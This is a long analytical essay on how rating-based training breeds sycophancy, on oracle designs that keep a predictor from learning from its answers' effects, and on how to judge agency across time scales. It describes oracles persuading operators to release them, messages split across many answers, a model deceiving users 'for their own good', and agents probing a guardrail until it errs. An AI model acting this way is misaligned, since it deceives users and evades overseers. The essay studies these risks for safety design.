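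For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false claim and half correct it. Every correction gets a reward of 0.1. Most agreeing answers get 0, but one in 20 is charming enough to get 0.8, so the average for agreement is 0.04. In the selection loop, the share of agreeing answers first falls to 49 percent, then rises to 53 percent in the third round and 69 percent after the fifth. The raters' preferences stay the same throughout, so a reversal in the trend is not by itself evidence that they have changed.

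Shapira and colleagues also scored prepared answers with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts in which a user suggested something false, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers to each of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers generated. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts. The researchers conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do, but did not test this.

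Sycophancy can also increase without updates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 frozen models a profile of the user just before the question, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. An assistant that remembers its users could therefore become more agreeable at the session scale. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

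### Where the pursuit lies

Suppose that after four rounds of selection, when 86 percent of answers agree with the user, raters start to prefer corrections as strongly as they once preferred agreement. Over the next three rounds, the share of agreeing answers falls to 69, 45 and then 23 percent. The training pipeline adapts in the sense of the adaptation test, but a frozen copy of the fourth-round model would still agree 86 percent of the time.

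The pipeline can lose this ability. After ten rounds in which raters favor agreement, only about one answer in 2,450 is a correction. If raters then come to prefer corrections but see only 1,000 new answers, there is a two-in-three chance that they will have no corrections to select.

The filter in booking-assistance provides further evidence because it acted as a barrier. The researchers blocked false confirmations, and training produced another way to avoid the bad rating that followed an honest report of the error. The refits at the bridge, by contrast, only settled somewhere else after the toll. The new behavior also meets Wright's condition, since it became common *because* it led to better ratings.

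High ratings are the goal in this case, and sycophancy is one means to it. The model can get high ratings without changing the user, as in political-questions, where it matched opinions users already had. In action-advice, it changed what users did, which raised their later ratings. This is closer to what people fear from an oracle, because training selected the advice for its effect on the user.

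For a few days in April, the pipeline's target differed from OpenAI's aims. The new version had done well with users, but OpenAI withdrew it because it conflicted with other things the company cared about. This counts against the objection that the pipeline has no standards of its own and that OpenAI is the real agent because it added the ratings signal, set its weight and approved the release. The target and the company's aims were closer in the Meta project, where engagement was the declared goal and the test for each new version.

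Another reply is that the tendency ends up in the model as well as the training pipeline. When ChatGPT gave a flattering answer on April 26, the model's training was over, so removing the ratings signal that day would not have changed the next answer. The models that Williams and colleagues trained also often carried what they had learned in one kind of conversation into another. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had not included such reasoning. It sometimes showed a willingness to deceive users for their own supposed good. This is weak evidence about what the model was aiming at, since written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

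The model may have learned a fixed association that leads it to encourage anyone who sounds dependent, or it may estimate what this particular user will reward and answer accordingly. In the second case, it selects an answer for its consequences within a single reply. The training data can't distinguish the two, because the users who sounded dependent also rewarded encouragement. An experimenter could separate them by giving the frozen model a user who shows every sign of dependence but mentions always giving a thumbs-down to advice that encourages a bad habit. If the model still encourages this user, it is repeating what earned good ratings in training. If it switches to honest advice, and switches back when the user's stated preference is reversed, it is pursuing approval at the answer scale, without further updates.

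## Predictors trained so that their answers never return as feedback

A chat assistant trained on ratings learns from how its answers affect people. Some researchers have tried to design oracles that people could consult for years without the model learning from such effects. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs, under the worst-case assumption that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes its reward, and knows at least one answer that would get people to release it.

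### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when a random event, the *erasure*, hides its answer from everyone. Suppose the city's bridge program works this way, with a 1 percent chance of erasure each morning, and that the crossing takes 40 minutes whenever drivers have no forecast. A morning then goes as follows:

1. The city asks how long the crossing will take at eight, and the oracle writes its answer to a sealed store.
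2. A random draw that the oracle can neither predict nor influence decides whether to erase the answer.
3. With probability 0.99, there is no erasure. The oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then does the city publish the forecast.
4. With probability 0.01, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system times the crossing and scores the oracle, for example with minus the squared error.

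The expected reward for an answer of x minutes is −0.01 × (40 − x)², which is highest at x = 40. An answer of 30, which would come true if the city published it, loses 1 point on average. If the oracle instead wrote a message that persuaded the staff to release it, it would earn nothing on the mornings when they read the message and a bad score on the others.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw its forecast. If the public saw it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network was trained only on episodes in which the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For example, the correct forecast under this training for a company that would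 have earned 6 is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Repeatedly refitting to published results would have moved the forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and eventually to 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit.

So the oracle's answers lose accuracy about the world in which people read them. Heitzig objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the forecast describes the wrong world. That is a serious defect for a driver who wants to know when to leave, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them. The 2014 Ebola projection, which assumed no further intervention, was such a forecast.

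Training is also slow with this design, since 500 training episodes at a 1 percent chance of erasure take about 50,000 questions. The design works only for questions that a machine can grade. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to test the treatment even in the erased episodes, when it hasn't read the answer.

### Erased mornings in a city that remembers

The calculation for the bridge assumed that the oracle has no influence on an erased morning. But drivers who have read its forecasts for months may have changed their habits. Suppose that on an erased morning half of their usual reaction to the last published forecast remains. If that forecast was p, the crossing takes 42.5 − p/4 minutes, and an oracle that keeps learning from erased mornings settles at 34. The crossing takes 40 minutes in a city without forecasts and 28 minutes when the city publishes 34, so the forecast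 is wrong in both cases. The oracle's earlier answers do return in its training data here, but the feedback only makes its forecasts converge, because nothing in the training rewards it for changing drivers' habits.

Other oracles can also influence an erased episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Independent operators could cause the same problem without asking twice. Suppose two navigation companies each run a counterfactual oracle for the bridge, and either company's forecast is enough to produce the full reaction. When one company erases its answer, drivers nearly always still see the other's. Each oracle therefore learns from mornings affected by the other's forecast, and both settle at about 30, the fixed point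 that erasure was meant to avoid. The companies could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are erased together. Like context swapping, erasure separates a learner from the effects of its answers only if nothing else connects the episodes.

### A short list of permitted answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a fixed list that its operators consider safe. People always read its answer, and its reward can depend on what happens afterward. For a list of stocks, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

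(number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1),

where the best performer of the week has rank 1. Suppose three stocks would gain 4, 3 and 0 percent, and that naming a stock adds 2 points to its gain. The oracle earns the full reward of 1 by naming the first stock, which then gains 6 percent. It also earns 1 by naming the second, which then gains 5 percent and overtakes the first. The reward gives it no reason to prefer the stock that would have won anyway.

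A list of permitted answers keeps out those that would free the oracle, but the oracle can still steer outcomes by choosing among the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is announced.

The list restricts the oracle less with each round. One choice from 32 answers carries 5 bits of information, so a question a day for a year allows 1,825 bits, or about 230 characters of plain text. An oracle that cared about later rewards could spell out a dangerous message in harmless pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. If operators split a question between several oracles, they have to settle each one's reward before asking the next. Otherwise, two oracles could each supply half of a message that frees them both.

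### What training would have to produce

Armstrong and O'Rourke specify what an oracle should maximize, but developers get a trained network, which may have learned something else. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes erasure in machine-learning terms, where an erased episode is one that developers select for training after the model has answered. Because the model cannot tell which episodes these will be, it has no basis for behaving differently in the others.

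In the discussion, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent does not optimize for tampering, and that the real problem is which goals the trained model ends up with. Wei Dai added that even a model whose goal is for its answer to match the recorded outcome could try to change the outcome. Training would have to produce a model that minimizes its error while acting as if it had no influence on the record, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

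A commenter, Ofer, described how a learning rule that checks only the current episode can still favor models that influence later ones. The rule leaves a model alone when it succeeds and replaces all its parameters with random ones when it fails. Suppose random replacement yields two kinds of working model equally often. One kind succeeds in 90 percent of episodes, and the other, which also makes later episodes easier for itself, succeeds in 99 percent. The first kind lasts 10 episodes on average and the second lasts 100, so the second accounts for 91 percent of the time that either is in use. A city that replaced its forecasting model after every large error would be using much the same rule.

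Ofer later agreed that the argument does not apply to gradient descent. According to Christiano, most commonly used algorithms converge, at least roughly, to optimizing each episode separately. This convergence can be imperfect, as with the Q-learner that came to cooperate with its past self. evhub also suggested that models whose objectives span more than one episode might be simpler and so easier for training to find.

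### Training on a fixed record

The Scientist AI program tries to avoid producing goals in the first place. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the intended system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, has published an overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), and a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

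The program first changes the training data. People write to persuade and to please, and a model that imitates their text may pick up their aims, so developers record most text as a claim by someone. For example, "The bridge will be jammed" becomes "the newspaper wrote on May 3 that the bridge would be jammed", and the predictor has to work out how likely the jam was.

The second ingredient is *consequence invariance*, under which the effects of the predictor's answers never feed back into its updates. The design aims for this as follows:

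1. Developers fix the dataset before training begins.
2. The dataset and a prior (the starting probabilities of different hypotheses) determine a target for every question, namely the probability given by Bayes' rule. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches this target everywhere.
3. Nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice between saved versions may reward or penalize a predictor for what its answers cause. This covers anticipated effects as well as observed ones.
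4. The predictor still learns to answer questions about its own influence, such as "What would happen if you announced 40?" Training treats the announcement as set from outside, so the predicted result never becomes a reason to announce 40.
5. Separate code, the *scaffold*, decides what to release, using criteria that people can inspect.

At the bridge, the predictor would report that announcing 40 minutes leads to a crossing time of 25 minutes, and that announcing 30 leads to 30. The scaffold would look for a number that matches the resulting crossing time, and so publish 30. At the bank with three fixed points, it could publish the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The oracle still selects one future over another, but by a written rule instead of one hidden in a network's weights.

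The fourth step is necessary because, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains, different policies can fit the same historical data equally well. A program that forecasts what will happen and one that forecasts what would happen if nobody read the answer both give 40 for every day before the release and differ only afterward. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately created cases of influence to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such "what if" questions accurately remains an open problem.

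### Swapping equally probable futures

Bengio and colleagues make the ban precise by considering every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. A process that favored predictors for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would not be consequence-invariant, because swapping the futures would reverse which predictors it favored.

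In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in this range comes true, so a predictor can steer the marker anywhere without losing accuracy. It could bring the marker to +10 and hold it there by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right.

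When left and right are swapped, an invariant predictor that forecasts 75 percent at −5 must forecast 25 percent at +5. The predictor aiming for +10 forecasts 75 percent at both positions, so it is not invariant. But a predictor that always pushes the marker toward zero is invariant, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable swaps exist, which they do not analyze.

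They require the training process to have this symmetry, because an untrained network will nearly always make lopsided errors. They also say that outsiders could hardly verify the symmetry from a system's behavior.

### Why coordinated harm might be rare

Even if training does not push toward dangerous predictors, it could produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound this probability by sorting predictors into bands of similar loss. At every step of training,

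probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

They expect R to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 percent and the errors were independent, the whole pattern would have a probability of 10^−20,000.

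That number depends almost entirely on the replies being independent, which Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not assume. A network uses the same weights for every reply, so if 1 percent of predictors had learned to overlook one kind of manipulation, each of them might approve all 10,000 replies, and R would be near 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues allow for such a case in the appendix, where they note that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

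Bengio's talk uses Go to make the same argument. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But a network trained only to predict experts' moves would play far better, without any reward for winning. Data produced by agents can thus supply coordination that the reward does not, so the argument depends heavily on whether recording text as claims prevents imitation.

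The theorem itself takes only a few lines to prove. The safety case depends on its assumptions:

- R is small for the harm in question, and C does not cancel this out.
- No training signal depends on the consequences of answers.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to bring about a particular outcome.
- A perfectly honest predictor, with its safety checks, would itself be safe over the whole period of use.

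Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that training might produce a network with a hidden goal. The predictor has to support its forecasts with statements in ordinary language and assign each statement a probability. A hidden goal would therefore have to appear in these statements or cause coordinated errors, which R already counts. They concede that beliefs the network cannot put into words might escape this check.

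There is little experimental evidence so far. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into claims but no finished algorithm, and they say nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. They propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

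### Users who ask again

The Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory between questions, but its users remember the answers. Suppose a founder asks about their company's chances of success in ten slightly different ways, gets honest estimates between 25 and 40 percent, and shows investors only the 40. The model has not changed, but the founder has selected an answer for its effect, and that answer then influences the company's future.

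Small effects can also add up. The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Suppose each answer raises them by 0.01, which is below the limit. If the increases accumulate over 1,000 answers, the probability of harm rises from one in a million to about 2 percent. The safety case therefore needs a separate assumption about the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave schemes that adjust the limit over time to future work.

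### Later records and later versions

The ban on feedback holds within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add outcomes observed after release to the dataset for a later run. That dataset can therefore reflect the effects of earlier answers, though in a better form than in the monthly refit at the bridge. It keeps all the old records, so a cancer hospital's predictor would still have data on the patients treated for fast-growing tumors, half of whom survived. It can also include past announcements, so the predictor could learn how they affect crossing times.

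This approach fails when the records leave out how an answer affected them. If police files record where officers found crimes but not where they patrolled, the predictor may be unable to separate crime from police attention. The theorem would not reveal the problem, because it measures danger against the beliefs the dataset supports.

Developers can also reintroduce feedback by choosing between trained predictors. Bengio and colleagues exclude deployment outcomes from the selection of future predictors, but a company can break this rule without changing its training code if it trains ten predictors and keeps the one whose clients renew their contracts. If the bound is as small as Bengio and colleagues hope, it still offers some protection. When each of the ten is dangerous with a probability of at most one in a billion, the chosen one is dangerous with a probability of at most one in 100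 million, however the company chooses. But the bound covers only harms that need extensive coordination. Many of the ten could slightly understate delays, and customers might well prefer those predictors.

A counterfactual oracle has the same weakness. If the city compared versions by their errors over a year of mornings when the forecast was erased, it would favor any version whose published forecasts on other mornings had made drivers' habits more regular.

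### A predictor inside an agent

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only for accuracy is not. Yet a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone always plays the move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not, and their guarantee does not cover such systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes.

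Nevertheless, one of LawZero's main planned uses for its predictor is as a guardrail inside agentic systems, blocking harmful actions by other AIs. An agent that keeps proposing actions until the guardrail approves one is in effect searching for the guardrail's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Asked about this use after the 2025 talk, Bengio said that developers would also have to design the agents not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

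## Which time scale should decide: the positions compared

When an agent keeps proposing actions until a guardrail approves one, the guardrail is passive but the whole system is searching. The bridge program raises a similar problem across time scales. It gives each driver a fixed answer, it settles over months of refits, and when versions compete, it survives because of its effects on traffic. Anyone who wants a single verdict on whether the program is an agent has to decide which time scale counts or explain why none has priority.

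### No privileged scale

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, argue that the definition of an agent makes sense only after observers specify what they are observing. An observable is a variable with a stated meaning and range of values, such as the forecast in minutes. A *level of abstraction* is a set of observables. In their account, an agent responds to stimuli, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

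Whether something has these properties can depend on how long one watches it. Someone who watches a rock from ten meters away for ten seconds won't see it respond to anything. Over a longer period, the rock erodes, and it absorbs heat by day and releases it at night.

Whether a system looks adaptive can also depend on how much detail one sees. Floridi and Sanders point out that a program that learns looks adaptable to a user who can't see its code, while someone who reads the code finds a program following rules that stay the same. Donald Michie's Menace, a 1961 machine that learned noughts and crosses, shows the effects of both detail and length of observation. It had a matchbox for each position, filled with colored beads that stood for moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, removed the beads that had led to a loss and added beads after a win. Menace doesn't adapt within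 a single game, but it does over a tournament, because it stops making losing moves. However, an observer who opens the boxes and counts the beads during the tournament sees a fixed rule applied to changing contents. The length of observation alone therefore can't settle whether Menace is adaptive.

Abel and colleagues extend the argument to four properties that they think agency requires, including adaptation. An agent must also have a boundary, but its location is open to interpretation. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. The third requirement is that an agent be the source of its action. A bird flapping its wings meets this requirement, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. Finally, an agent must have a goal, but almost anything can be described as having one. For example, a broken thermostat that always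 sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. Research on inferring rewards from behavior has a related problem because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. Ruling out such empty goals requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't define a frame mathematically or settle how to choose one.

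"Arbitrary" seems too strong. A train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but an observer can still get the speed wrong within a given frame. Similarly, a frame in which the bridge program has the goal of a 30-minute crossing implies that the crossing time will return to 30 minutes after the city introduces the tunnel toll, but it settles at 38. A frame that includes the refit and the drivers' reactions predicts this correctly.

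A level can also be accurate and still be a poor choice. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column appears to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random, so this view is useless for predicting them. They also require that when two levels are linked, the more detailed description respects the constraints that hold at the more abstract one. The person who saw Menace learn and the person who counted the beads can therefore translate each other's reports. Floridi has separately rejected the idea that any level is acceptable as long as it is explicit, since the resulting models can be ranked by how informative they are and how well they fit the data.

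Relativity to a frame thus leaves plenty of room for better and worse frames, given a question. It doesn't supply the question.

### The description that predicts best

Daniel Dennett's answer is to ask which description is most useful. To take the *intentional stance* toward a system is to predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To take the *physical stance* is to predict it from its makeup and the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this choice into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it optimizes. If an observer starts with even odds,

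probability of an agent = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over many possible agents, and D is the same average over many possible devices. A higher probability corresponds to a shorter description of the behavior, since its length is the negative logarithm of the probability.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description had a length of 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When it went straight to one balloon, the lengths were 18.2 and 11.3, which makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. A 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned to a different one. The device description had a length of 64.5. The agent description had a length of 30.3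 if the observer allowed the goal to change on the way and 92.1 if not, so the triangle counted as an agent only if the goal was allowed to change.

By this standard, a frozen system can qualify as goal-directed at the answer scale. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go without searching ahead. Describing the network by its weights takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts many of its moves. Yet the network would play the same moves if the rules changed so that the loser won, so it would fail the adaptation test.

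Extending a single trajectory could change the verdict, although Orseau and colleagues didn't demonstrate this. Suppose that stating the goal "keep the crossing at 30 minutes" takes 20 bits and stating the refit rule takes 50. If both predict ordinary months equally well, the goal is the shorter description by 30 bits, however long the log is. Suppose also that once the toll is introduced, correcting the goal's wrong predictions takes 5 extra bits a month. After six months the two descriptions are equally long, and from the seventh month the refit rule is shorter.

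An observer could keep describing the system as having a goal by saying that the goal has changed to 38 minutes. If each new goal adds 20 bits, the total rises to 40, which is still less than 50. A second toll raises it to 60, which is more than 50. Here a longer record makes an apparent agent look like a device because the record contains more disturbances, and ten more years of ordinary traffic would not have changed the result.

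A longer record can also have the opposite effect. In the contest between versions, suppose that each winning program takes 200 bits to describe separately. Describing the contest as a search for low error takes 500 bits once, plus 20 bits per winner for whatever the search leaves unexplained. The separate descriptions are shorter in total for two winners (400 bits against 540) but longer for three (600 against 560), and the gap grows with each additional winner.

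The advantage of describing a system as an agent rather than a device can't grow forever if the observer considers every computable device. One such device contains a general procedure for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which weakens this limit. Whether the system counts as an agent then depends partly on what the observer's own computer can do, which is reasonable for a theory of useful descriptions but odd for a theory of what the system is.

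Kenton and colleagues also object that the approach fails for very simple behavior, since no description of a single yes-or-no choice can be shorter than the choice itself. Repetition helps with that problem, but not with their complaint about lucky fits. The bridge log was evidence against the 30-minute goal only because the city happened to introduce a toll. Someone who can make such a change deliberately doesn't have to wait for a long record.

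### Counting the process that made the system

Kenton and colleagues' test gives different answers for a thermostat alone and for a thermostat together with its designers. If an object's origins always counted, the word "agent" would no longer separate a doorstop from a chess player. A carpenter would have cut the doorstop at another angle for a door with a larger gap. Similarly, a printer would have put another number in a table of melting points if tin melted at another temperature, and natural selection would have shaped a shell differently in other waters.

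The test doesn't imply this, because it attributes the adaptation to the carpenter and the doorstop together, and the doorstop alone still fails. The drawback of this defense is that any system that includes a carpenter counts as an agent, whatever the carpenter makes.

Asking what the process responded to is more informative. The makers of the table responded to measurements of tin, and they would have printed the same number regardless of how readers would use it. A pipeline that trains a chat assistant on ratings responds to how the assistant's answers affect users. Both processes would have adapted, but only the assistant's answers were shaped by their effects on readers, so counting the process in this way doesn't turn every artifact into the worrying kind of agent.

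Deciding by history faces a harder problem. A technician's error could, by luck, produce weights identical to those of an assistant trained on ratings. The two copies would flatter the same users in the same words and respond identically to every new prompt. If origin decides, they differ in a way that no future conversation could reveal. Origin is still good evidence about a model whose behavior nobody has tested. It also helps predict the next model, because the training pipeline can produce the same result again and the accident almost certainly can't. Neither use requires assuming that the agency passes into the weights.

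Counting the makers may appeal partly because people want to hold someone responsible. But Floridi and Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an artificial system can be a source of good or evil actions without mental states or responsibility. A frozen assistant could then be the source of harmful advice while the company that trained it bears the blame. When judging responsibility, we can therefore look much further back than when judging what the model will do next.

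### Counting only what the system does now

On the opposite view, only the deployed system matters, and its history is irrelevant. This gives a sensible result for the thermostat, whose designers may no longer be involved. It also suits users, who interact with the current weights rather than the training run that produced them.

The view has a problem when today's answers already shape the next version. In the earlier example of selection by ratings, four rounds raised the share of agreeing answers from 10 to 86 percent. Suppose an inspector examines each of the five versions on its release day and asks only whether that model, as it stands, responds to changes in its consequences. The inspector could truthfully answer no all five times. The inspector would never report that selection was moving the answers toward agreement, although users would have experienced the shift.

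A defender can reply that the pipeline is also running now, so the inspector should have examined it too. This is a good reply, but it changes the position. "Now" then refers to every process that can still turn the effects of today's answers into different answers later, rather than to the current weights. This excludes the thermostat's designers, whose work is finished, but includes the ratings pipeline.

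This amended version seems better than either original. It can also be tested by changing how users react today, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether any later answer differs. One difficulty is that a process can pause. A company that stores its chat logs without training on them has no active loop, but if it trains a model on those logs in three years, today's reactions will have shaped that model. The inspector can't tell whether this will happen by examining the current system, because it depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

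### Who leads depends on who is slower

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study programs that classify people who try to get a better result, such as a spam filter and the spammers who reword their messages to evade it. They show that the relative speed of the two sides matters, as well as the length of time considered.

Earlier work treated this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower gives the best response. The filter's owner led by deploying a filter, and the spammers reacted at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time. They divide time into *epochs*, each with one update by the slower side followed by a fixed number of updates by the faster side.

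If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the emails most likely to get past it. The owner therefore has to choose a filter with this response in mind, and so leads. Now suppose that the owner retrains every two hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, so that there are 84 retrainings for each change. The filter that was running when the spammers wrote their emails is soon replaced, and the number of clicks that week depends on the filter that results from retraining on the new emails. The spammers now lead, because they do best by choosing emails that result in a lenient filter.

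Each order of play has its own equilibrium:

- At the *owner's equilibrium*, the model has the lowest loss the owner can get once people have responded to it as well as they can.
- At the *people's equilibrium*, people's behavior gives them the best result they can get once the owner has fitted the best model to it.

The main theorem is that learning leads, on average, to the owner's equilibrium when the owner adapts more slowly than the people, and to the people's equilibrium when the owner adapts faster. This happens because the faster side has nearly finished adapting by the time the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore sees the results of its choice after the other side has responded, and if it learns from those results, it ends up with the choice that draws the response most favorable to it.

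One of their examples uses linear regression. In a version with simple numbers, a program predicts people's performance by multiplying one reported feature by a slope. If people report the feature honestly, it equals their true performance, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Everyone wants a high prediction and can inflate the feature by up to 2. If everyone inflates it by a, the best slope is 1/(1 + a²), and the inflation raises each prediction by a/(1 + a²).

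If the owner leads, it expects the full inflation of 2 and chooses a slope of 0.2. People gain 0.4, and the owner's loss (half the average squared error) is also 0.4. If people lead, they learn to inflate by only 1, because inflating more would reduce the feature's weight at the next refit. The slope is then 0.5, people gain 0.5, and the owner's loss falls to 0.25, so both sides are better off than when the owner leads.

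Zrnic and colleagues prove that in their logistic regression setting, too, neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations with 50,000 epochs, both sides often did clearly better, but in other settings the two equilibria coincided. The paper doesn't show that this holds for other kinds of models or for people with other aims.

The result suggests that frequent updates can make a platform easier for its users to steer, even though a platform that updates every hour looks like the one shaping its slow-moving users. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers who took advantage of the pricing algorithm's constant adjustments by logging off together, waiting for it to register a shortage, and coming back when fares had surged.

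The slower side does not always lead, however. Drivers at the bridge react within days and the engineer refits once a month, so the program is the slower side. It still ends at a fixed point, because refitting does not compare forecasts by the responses they produce. In the theorem, a slow owner tries slightly different models and moves toward those with a lower loss after people have reacted. For the lender, the owner's equilibrium is the same as the performative optimum, and ordinary refits missed it for the same reason. Meta's week-long comparisons of its character models came closer to what the theorem's slow owner does.

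The theorem also assumes a large difference in speed and people whose pace is fixed. If both sides could choose their pace and both preferred to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, which Zrnic and colleagues remark might prevent any interaction. Even so, naming a time scale is not enough to settle who is steering, because weekly retraining can lead users who adapt within hours and follow users who take a year.

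### Choosing the scale by the intervention

A practical proposal is to pick the scale at which one can intervene. A user can clear a conversation, an engineer can change the training data, and a manager can change the rule for choosing versions. Each would then look for an agent at the scale they can change. The table compares the cases in these terms.

| Case | What adapts | Scale | Would it adapt differently if consequences changed? | What would stop it |
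|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender scored by a model fitted to past clicks | The user model and the policy trained on it | Retraining | Yes, though nothing compares posts by their later effects | Fit the user model to people who have seen no earlier posts |
| Frozen bank-run forecaster asked every morning | The published number and the depositors | Session | It may settle elsewhere, but doesn't choose where | Take the last published forecast out of its input |
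| Lending model with ordinary refits | The parameters | Retraining | It tracks a new stable point, not the lowest error | Stop refitting |
| Lending model with trial deployments | The choice of model | Selection | Yes, toward low error after borrowers react | Compare all models on the same borrowers |
| Patrol forecaster | The crime records | Retraining | Yes for recorded crime, very slowly; no for accuracy | Discount crimes found in heavily patrolled areas |
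| Clinical risk score | Doctors' treatment choices, then the refitted forecasts | Session, then retraining | The frozen score would not; a refit might change the forecast without changing treatment | Stop using the score as a cutoff for treatment |
| Short-sighted learners with an outer loop | The population of learners | Selection | Yes, toward a high score at evaluation | Remove the outer loop |
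| Chat assistant trained on ratings | The tendency to agree | Retraining and selection | Yes, toward high ratings | Remove the ratings from training and from the choice of version |
| Predictor trained on a fixed record | Nothing during use; possibly later versions | Selection, if at all | By design, no | Keep results from deployment out of the choice of version |

The proposal has three advantages. It gives an observer a reason to prefer one frame to another, a choice Abel and colleagues left open. It also fits Kenton and colleagues' advice to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure and intervene on it. And interventions can provide evidence that a passive log can't, as the toll did.

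Taken literally, though, this position makes agency depend on the observer's power. A user who can only close the chat window would conclude that nothing beyond the session matters, even while the pipeline kept selecting for ratings. Whether a loop exists at the retraining scale depends on what would happen if someone changed the users' reactions, even if this user can't. Where there is something agent-like should therefore be judged by the interventions that anyone could make, although the interventions available to a particular person should still determine where that person starts work.

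Stopping a process also doesn't show whether it was pursuing a goal. Freezing the model halts both the ordinary lending refits and the trial deployments, although only the trials were pursuing lower error. The last column of the table therefore can't replace the one before it. To test whether a system pursues something, an engineer has to change the effects of its answers while leaving the loop intact.

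The right scale for a repair can also differ from the scale of the cause. The probable causes of ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 lay in training, but OpenAI's quickest remedy was a new system prompt. That helped with the next answer but would not have kept the same reward signals from producing a similar model later. Blocking a single behavior is even less effective if the selection behind it continues, as it did with the booking assistant.

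Updating less often to weaken a loop reduces the rounds of drift, but it also slows the owner relative to the users. If the owner keeps choosing versions by their results, longer gaps give users time to adapt fully to each version, and the owner then sees which version moves them most profitably. A regulator who required a company to retrain once a year instead of once a week, without restricting how it chose between versions, might turn the company from a follower into a leader.
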